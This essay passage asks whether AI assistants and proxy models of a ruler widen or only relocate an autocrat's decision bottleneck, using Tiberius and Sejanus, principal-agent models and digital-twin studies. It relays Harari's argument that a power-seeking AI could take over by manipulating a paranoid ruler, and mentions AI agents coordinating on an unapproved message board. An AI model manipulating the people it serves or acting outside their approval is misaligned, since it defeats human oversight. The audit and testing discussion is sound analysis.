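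The ruler is more likely to discover this than a clerk's private habits. He can read the instructions in an afternoon, change them in a minute, and ask for a list of every change since last year. But he has to think of the loophole. A court caught the Dutch designers, and an autocrat who controls his courts loses that source of correction. The officials most likely to know about a loophole are those who gain from it, so they are unlikely to tell him.

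### The emperor's letters

The staff's instructions always leave some decisions to the assistant. If they write "pass up whatever threatens public order", the assistant has to judge whether a strike or a bread queue qualifies. It also chooses the wording of its summaries. "Residents allege that the dam is unsafe" and "residents report water in forty cellars" could both summarize the same letters, and a ruler would probably react differently to each. No single line in the instructions produced the first version, so he can't correct it by deleting one. He can read some of the original letters, or have a second assistant summarize them and compare the results.

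Yuval Harari thinks this control over what the ruler hears is the weakest point of an autocracy. His example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who left Rome for good in AD 26 and settled on the island of Capri. Sejanus, the commander of his guard, remained his link to the capital. According to the historian Tacitus, Sejanus had encouraged the move because it would let him control access to Tiberius and most of the emperor's letters, which soldiers of the guard carried.

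Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, argues that when one person has all the power, "whoever controls that person controls the empire". No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In an autocracy, he says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". In a passage from his book *Nexus*, quoted by katxwoods on Reddit in *The easiest way for an AI to seize power*, he suggests that an AI seeking power would do better to ingratiate itself with "some paranoid Tiberius" than to escape from a laboratory. According to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, the book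 describes a dictator's dilemma, in which the ruler must choose between trusting AI and depending on untrustworthy subordinates.

Harari does not test how easily an AI could manipulate a suspicious ruler, and Tiberius did eventually turn on Sejanus, having him executed in AD 31. The ancient historian Josephus says Antonia, the emperor's sister-in-law, had warned Tiberius in a letter carried by her own trusted slave, which kept it out of the guard's hands. If that is right, one letter outside the gatekeeper's control was enough to alert him. But Tiberius needed another officer, Macro, to make the arrest. Macro took over the guard, and Tacitus reports that he later had the dying emperor smothered, though ancient accounts of the death differ.

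Harari's case also depends on an AI that seeks power, or on a person using it to get power. But a gatekeeper can distort a ruler's decisions without any such aim. For example, an assistant might rank letters about water too low every day, even though nobody gains from it.

A gatekeeper gains power as more of the state connects through it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count this among the advantages of a headquarters. If eighty provinces dealt with one another directly, each would need a link to the other seventy-nine, for a total of 6,320 links counted in both directions. A central office needs only eighty. The centre can also punish a province by cutting it off from the whole network. If an assistant runs those eighty links, whoever controls the assistant can cut off a province too, and its governor would have no other way to complain.

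### Inside the agencies

The AI systems in the agencies decide every case that nobody refers to a superior. They also supply much of the information the ruler's assistant receives, and the people who run them may prefer that it receive less.

Aghion and Tirole show when a subordinate gains from helping a superior learn about a case. Suppose a minister has a 90 percent chance of knowing his options well, and the ruler's favourite option is worth 30 percent as much to him as his own favourite. He can expect 30 percent of his favourite's value if the ruler is informed and 90 percent if the ruler is ignorant, so he keeps quiet. He would share what he knew only if the ruler's favourite were worth more than 90 percent as much to him as his own. A ministry in this position has good reason to connect the palace assistant to its databases slowly, or to connect it to the wrong ones.

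A well-informed ruler may also find that his ministers stop investigating. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a minister gains less from learning about a case when the ruler is more likely to know about it too. If an assistant raises that likelihood from 10 to 60 percent, the minister's expected gain falls from 90 to 40 percent of the value he places on getting his preferred option. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior does best to have more subordinates than he can properly supervise, because being overloaded makes his promise not to interfere believable. A promise to work less would not be believable, because he could always return to the office.

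AI may change this result, because software keeps working whether or not its recommendations are followed. If the agencies' systems do the investigating, the ruler can look closely at any case without weakening the investigation. He would still discourage people who have to investigate in person, such as an engineer inspecting a dam.

The ruler can find out what the agencies' systems do from results outside the files, such as water levels and contractors' invoices. Whether he can undo a decision depends on how much he loses by reversing it. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without asking and the principal reviews the result afterwards. Suppose the ruler loses 30 by reversing a decision, and a better one would gain him either 10 or 100. He reverses it only when the gain is 100, and otherwise the agent's decision stands. That suits a ruler who cares only about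 large errors. But decisions quickly become harder to reverse when other systems act on them. If the tax office wrongly seizes a widow's house, the ruler can give it back the next morning, but he can hardly do so a year later, when the new owner has sold it and the bank has lent against it.

### The unit that updates the model

The company or government unit that trains the model influences what the assistant treats as normal, alarming or polite when the staff's instructions don't cover it. For Putin's annual call-in, that company is Sberbank. An update changes these defaults in every copy at once. If a new version decides one case in 200 differently, a state that uses it for ten million decisions a year gets 50,000 different outcomes that no one in the palace chose.

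Palace staff can detect such changes with little effort by keeping 1,000 old cases, running them through the old and new versions of the assistant before each update, and reading the ones that come out differently. If one case in 200 changes, they would read about five. This won't reveal a blind spot that both versions share, and the cases have to resemble the ones that matter. A set of tax files, for example, would not reveal a sudden change in how the assistant describes a general.

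The palace can easily reverse an update if it has its own copy of the old version. A ruler who rents the assistant from a foreign company may be unable to get the old version back, and he could lose the assistant altogether in a dispute with that company's government. An autocrat therefore has reason to accept a weaker model that runs on his own machines, even though the governors' models may then be better than his.

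### Why able helpers are dangerous

The people who build and instruct the assistant need to be skilled, and rulers have long had trouble with able subordinates. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, argues that a dictator may prefer a mediocre vizier because an able one is better at judging which plots against the dictator will succeed.

Suppose a plotter asks the vizier to open the palace gate. Half of all plotters are strong and win 80 percent of the time, and the other half are weak and win 10 percent. The vizier values success at 100, and if the plot fails he loses his life, which he also values at 100. A dull vizier can't tell the plotters apart, so he sees a 45 percent chance of success, expects to lose 10 (45 − 55), and stays loyal. An able vizier recognises a strong plotter, expects to gain 60 (80 − 20), and opens the gate. In this invented example,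 the two viziers want the same things, and the able one is dangerous only because of his skill.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times article by one of the paper's co-authors, calls the paper's model a "toy model", useful for illustration but often impractical for precise forecasts. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the danger comes from the right-hand man himself. The model predicts three kinds of ruler. Some, like Idi Amin of Uganda, trust nobody enough to have a regular deputy, often because they are not competent enough to win a struggle against one. Others choose someone neither too able nor too dull, as Stalin chose Molotov. A very competent ruler can risk appointing a very competent deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü.

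An AI assistant seems to escape the problem because it could judge the plotters as well as the able vizier does but has no use for the reward. A ruler could then have a skilled adviser without ambition, rather than settle for another Tahsin Pasha.

But the assistant's engineers could still gain from betraying the ruler. The head of the unit that runs it could be as dangerous as an able vizier, and would also have access to everybody's letters through the assistant. A dictator who applies Egorov and Sonin's lesson to that post would appoint someone loyal and mediocre, and get a worse assistant. The trade-off between loyalty and competence then applies to a few dozen engineers instead of thousands of officials, which helps the ruler if he can watch a few dozen people closely. A plotter could also steal the assistant's records, including its judgements of who is strong and who is weak, whereas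 a vizier kept those judgements in his head.

Nor does a lack of ambition guarantee obedience. The OpenAI agents that coordinated on an unapproved message board had no throne to gain either.

Gehlbach's types suggest that an assistant could affect the ruler's human staff in two different ways. It might make a weak ruler confident enough to appoint able ministers, or it might do so much of their work that he no longer needs any, and his government would look more like Amin's.

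### Dismiss, audit or duplicate

Defenders of the expansion view reply that a ruler can switch off an AI gatekeeper, test it as often as he likes, or run a second one beside it, options Tiberius never had with Sejanus.

Dismissing an assistant is certainly safer than dismissing an official, since software doesn't command guards who could resist. But it becomes harder as the state comes to depend on the assistant. The Dutch agencies no longer had their case managers, and a ruler who had let the palace clerks go would have to replace one assistant with another, perhaps from the same company.

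How well an audit works depends on how the ruler does it. Reading a random sample of what the assistant discarded works badly when important matters are rare. In the earlier model with a million decisions, triage discards about 997,000 matters, of which 50 are important. A ruler who read 1,000 of them would have about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one important matter.

Planting test letters works better. If the ruler has sixty letters written about serious problems and the assistant forwards every one to him, he can be about 95 percent sure that it misses fewer than one in twenty letters of that kind. Reading them beforehand at five minutes each takes him five hours. The test covers only problems that he or his aide thought of, and the aide must not be working with the engineers.

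Adding a second assistant can reduce the share of important matters the ruler sees. Suppose two assistants each catch 95 percent of important matters, raise false alarms on 0.2 percent of the rest, and make their mistakes independently. If the ruler is sent everything that either one flags, almost every important matter is included, but the total rises from 2,948 matters to about 4,990. He has time for only 3,000, so the share of important matters he sees falls from 95 to about 60 percent. If he is sent only what both flag, he gets about 906 matters and sees 90 percent of the important ones, with two thirds of his time left over. He could spend that time on some of the matters where the two disagree.

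The gain disappears if both assistants make the same mistakes, which is likely when one company trained both. If the second assistant also misses four fifths of what the first misses, 4 percent of matters still get past both. The ruler would do better to buy the second assistant from a rival company and use it for a few weeks a year to check the first.

These remedies take little effort, and no earlier ruler had them. But they depend on the ruler suspecting something or testing routinely. They work best on the palace's own assistant, because he controls it. He can't inspect the agencies' systems as easily, and there are far more of them.

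### Where each view expects decisions to settle

The two views differ least over routine matters such as the monthly review of a widow's tax relief. Both expect the agencies' systems to handle the review, but they disagree about whether the amount follows the ruler's rule or somebody's interpretation of "fair".

When two agencies disagree, each wants the ruler to hear its side. This supports the view that assistants expand the bottleneck, because an assistant can put both cases on one page, and the losing agency has a reason to complain if the page is unfair. On the view that assistants only move the bottleneck, the agencies' systems will negotiate a compromise before the matter reaches the ruler, since each agency may prefer a guaranteed half of what it wants to the ruler's unpredictable choice.

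Triage may well miss exceptional matters, such as a dam failing in a new way. Such matters are also often urgent, and Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with less time checks proposals less and is more likely to rubber-stamp them. They raise the possibility that an agent would delay a proposal the principal might dislike, to leave less time for checking. A governor who wants the 40 million could wait until the river is rising. An assistant that can check his figures in a minute makes this delay less useful, provided the figures are in the files.

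| Matter | Expansion view | Relocation view |
|---|---|---|
| Routine: a widow's monthly relief | Agency systems, applying a rule the ruler set and can test | Agency systems, with designers and models supplying what the rule means |
| Contested: the army and the transport ministry want the same bridge | The ruler, who sees both cases side by side | The two agencies' systems, which settle it between them, or whoever writes the ruler's summary |
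| Exceptional: a dam fails in a new way | The ruler, using the time saved on other matters | Whoever or whatever acts first on the spot, with the ruler approving it afterwards |

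## Could a model of the ruler decide in the ruler's place?

Every remedy so far still requires the ruler to read something, whether test letters, changed instructions or the matters that triage passes up to him. In the boldest version of the expansion view, he reads no cases. An AI proxy, a model built to decide as he would, settles them in his name, much as Patel's copied chief executive would run a firm. The palace can run as many copies as it can pay for, so the number of decisions is no longer a problem.

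### What a proxy would learn from

The obvious material for training the proxy is the ruler's past decisions. At 12,000 a year, ten years of rule would leave 120,000 files, each with an outcome. Some would teach the proxy the wrong thing, because if the ruler signed the widow's letter without reading it, the file shows the second clerk's idea of mercy. The palace would have to pick out the rulings he made himself, such as those in which he changed the draft.

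Files also seldom record why the ruler chose as he did, but interviews can fill in some of the reasons. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about topics from their childhood to current issues and following up on their answers. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. The imitations were only slightly less accurate with four fifths of the transcript removed.

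The ruler can also write down principles, such as "no widow loses her house over her husband's debts". These cover cases that nobody has brought to him yet, but he has to say which principle takes priority when two conflict. Finally, he can correct the proxy. Each time he overrules it, the palace adds the case and his reason to the record.

Engineers can put this material in the model's instructions, let it look up similar past rulings, or adjust the model itself on examples (fine-tuning). *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning better captured how a person chats, while looking things up better captured their opinions and preferences, which should matter more to a ruler.

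It is easier to test whether a model sounds like someone than whether it decides like them. Wellyanto and colleagues built a clone of one of the paper's authors from ten years of messages. People who knew the author then played a game of guessing which writer was real. They picked the clone over a friend impersonating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the clone in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could be chance. Even a perfect score would not show that the clone decides as the author would. A proxy that writes in the ruler's voice could convince people of a refusal he would never have made.

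### How well models imitate particular people

Researchers call models of particular people digital twins, and usually test them on surveys. Park and colleagues tested theirs on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time. Twins given only facts such as age, race and party did only slightly better, at 60.4 percent. Twins given an interview with the person and the person's answers to other survey questions were right 72.8 percent of the time.

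People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own first answers only 79.5 percent of the time. The best-informed twins therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the popular answer and being as consistent as the person. The often-quoted figure of 85 percent, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) takes from an earlier version of this work, is the twins' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. On that measure, the newer twins score about 92 percent.

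The twins did worse when participants played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys didn't help there, and predicting the average choice for everybody worked about as well. Like these games, a ruler's decisions have something at stake.

New questions are harder too. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. It compared the twins' answers with those that 1,784 of these people gave in 19 new studies, on matters such as hiring algorithms and sharing news articles. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Earlier tests looked more promising, but they used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training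 data.

More information about each person may not help much. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), twins given 500 of a person's own answers scored 0.757, and twins given only demographic facts scored 0.765.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can look accurate and still miss the person. Suppose most rulers would cancel 50 percent of a widow's debt and this one would cancel 70. A twin that predicts 52 is fairly close, but it has captured only 2 of the 20 points that distinguish him. Ahn and colleagues measured these differences from the average in about 2,000 people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. More than half of the variation was stable, and most of the stable part was specific to the question, like one person's dislike of coriander. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent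 of this question-specific part. The model, which had the person's other answers but not that one, recovered about 10 percent.

A proxy would therefore be most reliable on questions the ruler has already answered, which a clerk could look up in a good index. The twins did better at predicting whether people supported particular policies, which is closer to a ruler's work. They recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on those questions, compared with less than 1 percent on most others. Newer models may also do better. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, released after the models that Ahn and colleagues tested, and its twins agreed with their own person 73 percent of the time and with a generic twin 64 percent of the time.

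The test closest to a ruler's work comes from *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used 110 US Supreme Court cases with one majority opinion and one dissent. Ten models scored each justice's earlier opinions on fourteen questions, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose. The models then used that profile, without the justice's name, to predict the justice's yes or no answer in each case. They were right 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, and the best model reached 71.2 percent.

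The average combines 82.9 percent accuracy on the justice who wrote for the Court with 40.6 percent on the dissenter. Without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer in 91 percent of cases, mostly because they had memorised the ruling. The profiles therefore did move them towards the dissenters, but the models still got the dissenters wrong more often than right. Dissents are the equivalent of the choices peculiar to a ruler, which are the ones he most needs a proxy for, since any sensible official could make the others.

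### Storing a ruler's values

Suppose engineers solve this and build a faithful proxy. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, that AI could then apply the same values for a very long time. One goal they say a system could hold is always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted, and that group could be a single autocrat.

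They argue that a stored mind would preserve more than writing does. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw, but a stored mind could answer such questions. Copies in many places, with software that corrects errors, would keep it from decaying.

The harder problem is that a system must learn about the world to be useful, and learning might change its values. The institution could therefore consult a fresh copy of the original on each unclear case. It could also give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts depended on the order, the institution could choose a safe option, even if it was not ideal. Other AI systems would carry out the decisions, and the institution would test them often and reset them to a trusted state. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares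 this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, who helped to frame the US Constitution, and treating their answers as final.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and that developers know how to give it the intended goals. To last for millions of years, the institution must also face no serious military or economic rival. It might have to hold back some philosophical or technological progress to avoid questions that the stored values can't settle. They claim only that this is feasible, and are more confident about storing the values than about keeping AI systems faithful to them.

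They also think that a roughly accurate copy is often good enough, since a system that enforces a weapons ban can misjudge a few borderline cases and still work. But a ruler who wants every widow's debt decided as he would decide it needs the borderline cases to be right too.

### When is the proxy's decision the ruler's?

Doctors face a similar question when a patient is unconscious. In many countries, a relative must choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called "substituted judgment". *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that the answer should settle the matter. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of the individual patient, partly because relatives often guess wrong.

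The proxy's decision might count as the ruler's if he would have chosen the same, if he would endorse it on reflection, or if he can find out about it and reverse it. These standards, and there may be others, can lead to different answers about the same order.

Suppose the governor of the river province insulted the ruler at dinner last week, and his request for 40 million to repair the dam arrives today. The ruler would refuse it today out of spite, but after a few days he would approve it because he doesn't want the town to flood.

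| What the proxy does | Would he have chosen the same today? | Would he endorse it on reflection? | Can he find out and reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and he sees the refusal in January | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuses, and he hears of it after the flood | Yes | No | No |
| Approves, and he sees the approval before any money goes out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approves, and he hears of it once the dam is finished | No | Yes | No |

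The first standard is not enough on its own, because in the second row the proxy has copied the ruler exactly and he may still be horrified by the result. The standard also doesn't specify how well informed the imagined ruler is. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal signs whatever the agent proposes, so an exact copy of an overworked ruler would sign whatever the ministry sent. The palace presumably wants to know what he would choose if he had read the file, and it can check this only on cases he does read. He could decide 200 such cases before seeing the proxy's answers, then decide some again two weeks later to measure his own consistency.

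Having the proxy decide as the ruler would on reflection fixes the problem of temper but lets the proxy overrule him. An official who approved money the ruler would refuse now, because the ruler would thank him later, would be disobeying him. Reflection may also not lead to a single answer. If the ruler would approve after hearing the engineer first but refuse after hearing the treasurer first, he has no settled view for the proxy to find.

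The third standard matters because predicting a decision is different from making it. A foreign spy with an equally good model could predict all the ruler's orders without deciding any of them. The widow's payment of half was the ruler's decision because she would have paid a third if he had ordered that instead. A proxy's decision is the ruler's in the same way only if it would change when his wishes changed. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a position paper on personal AI agents, similarly counts the ability to revise goals and redirect action as part of human agency.

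The power to reverse decisions is not enough by itself. A ruler who can overturn any of ten million decisions but hears of only 3,000 is in the same position as he was with his ministers. The most defensible test of whether a model can decide in his place probably requires both that it closely match his own decisions on cases he has judged and that he have a real chance to change the rest.

### New cases, changed minds and unseen mistakes

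In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) raises a dilemma for models of individual patients that also applies to models of rulers. If the records show what the person wanted, doctors can read them without a model. If they don't, the model fills the gap with what similar people want, and its answer sounds just as personal as one based on the records.

Some cases fall between the two. Park and colleagues found that interviews contained the answer to about one scored question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no boss. In a state with ten million decisions a year, even a proxy that only matched cases to past rulings would do work no clerk could. Unlike the doctor, palace staff can also ask the ruler.

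The proxy still has to know when to ask the ruler. One option is to run several copies of it and send the ruler any case on which they disagree. But models tend to be confident where people are unsure. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared people and language models on invented choices between two patients. Even after fine-tuning on human decisions, the models picked a patient in more than three quarters of the cases where people were undecided. Copies that share this confidence would agree on cases the ruler would have found hard, so those cases would not be sent to the ruler.

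The ruler's views also change. A proxy that had learned to decide without Stalin from his order of September 1933 would have infuriated him within weeks. People whose views change less are easier to model. In the Supreme Court test, giving more weight to recent opinions raised accuracy by only 0.2 points over a plain average, and using only the latest evidence lowered it by about 3 points.

Regular updates can keep the proxy close to a ruler whose views change slowly. Comparing the proxy with a stored original, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, would detect drift, but it would also flag every change the ruler wanted. Only he can tell drift from a change he wanted, and he may find this harder each year as he stops forming opinions on subjects he no longer reads about, such as dams. Once he dies, nobody can correct the proxy for him, although it could keep issuing orders in his name.

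The ruler can also correct the proxy only on cases he sees. Suppose it matches him on 99 percent of ten million decisions a year. It gets the other 100,000 wrong, and a random sample of 1,000 decisions would show him about ten of those errors. If the ten are examples of a few general faults, such as treating fishing villages too harshly, correcting them could fix thousands of decisions. If each is a separate quirk, correcting them leaves the other 99,990 errors in place. Ahn and colleagues' results point towards quirks, because the stable differences between people were about 8.5 times as large on particular questions as in their general tendencies.

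Those who think assistants expand the bottleneck can reply that human ministers also misjudge the ruler, and that most of the 100,000 errors would be small. A ruler may well prefer a proxy that is wrong about one widow in a hundred to a ministry that is wrong about one in five. This is a good argument for using a proxy on routine cases, but a weaker one for the dam, where one wrong refusal could cause a deadly flood in a town.

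### Which side a perfect proxy would support

A perfect proxy would decide every case as the ruler would if he read the file himself, follow him when he changed his mind, and show him anything he might want to reverse. The expansion view would then be right about control, because one person's wishes would settle the widow's debt, the quarrel over the bridge and the repair of the dam, however many decisions the state made.

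The relocation view would still be right about attention. The ruler's reach would fall to the few matters he chose to handle himself, and his coverage would fall with it. He would get his way without widening the bottleneck, because almost no decisions would need his attention. His rule would then depend on keeping control of the proxy. Anyone who could alter it would govern in his name and writing style, and he would no longer be reading the cases that might have warned him of the change.
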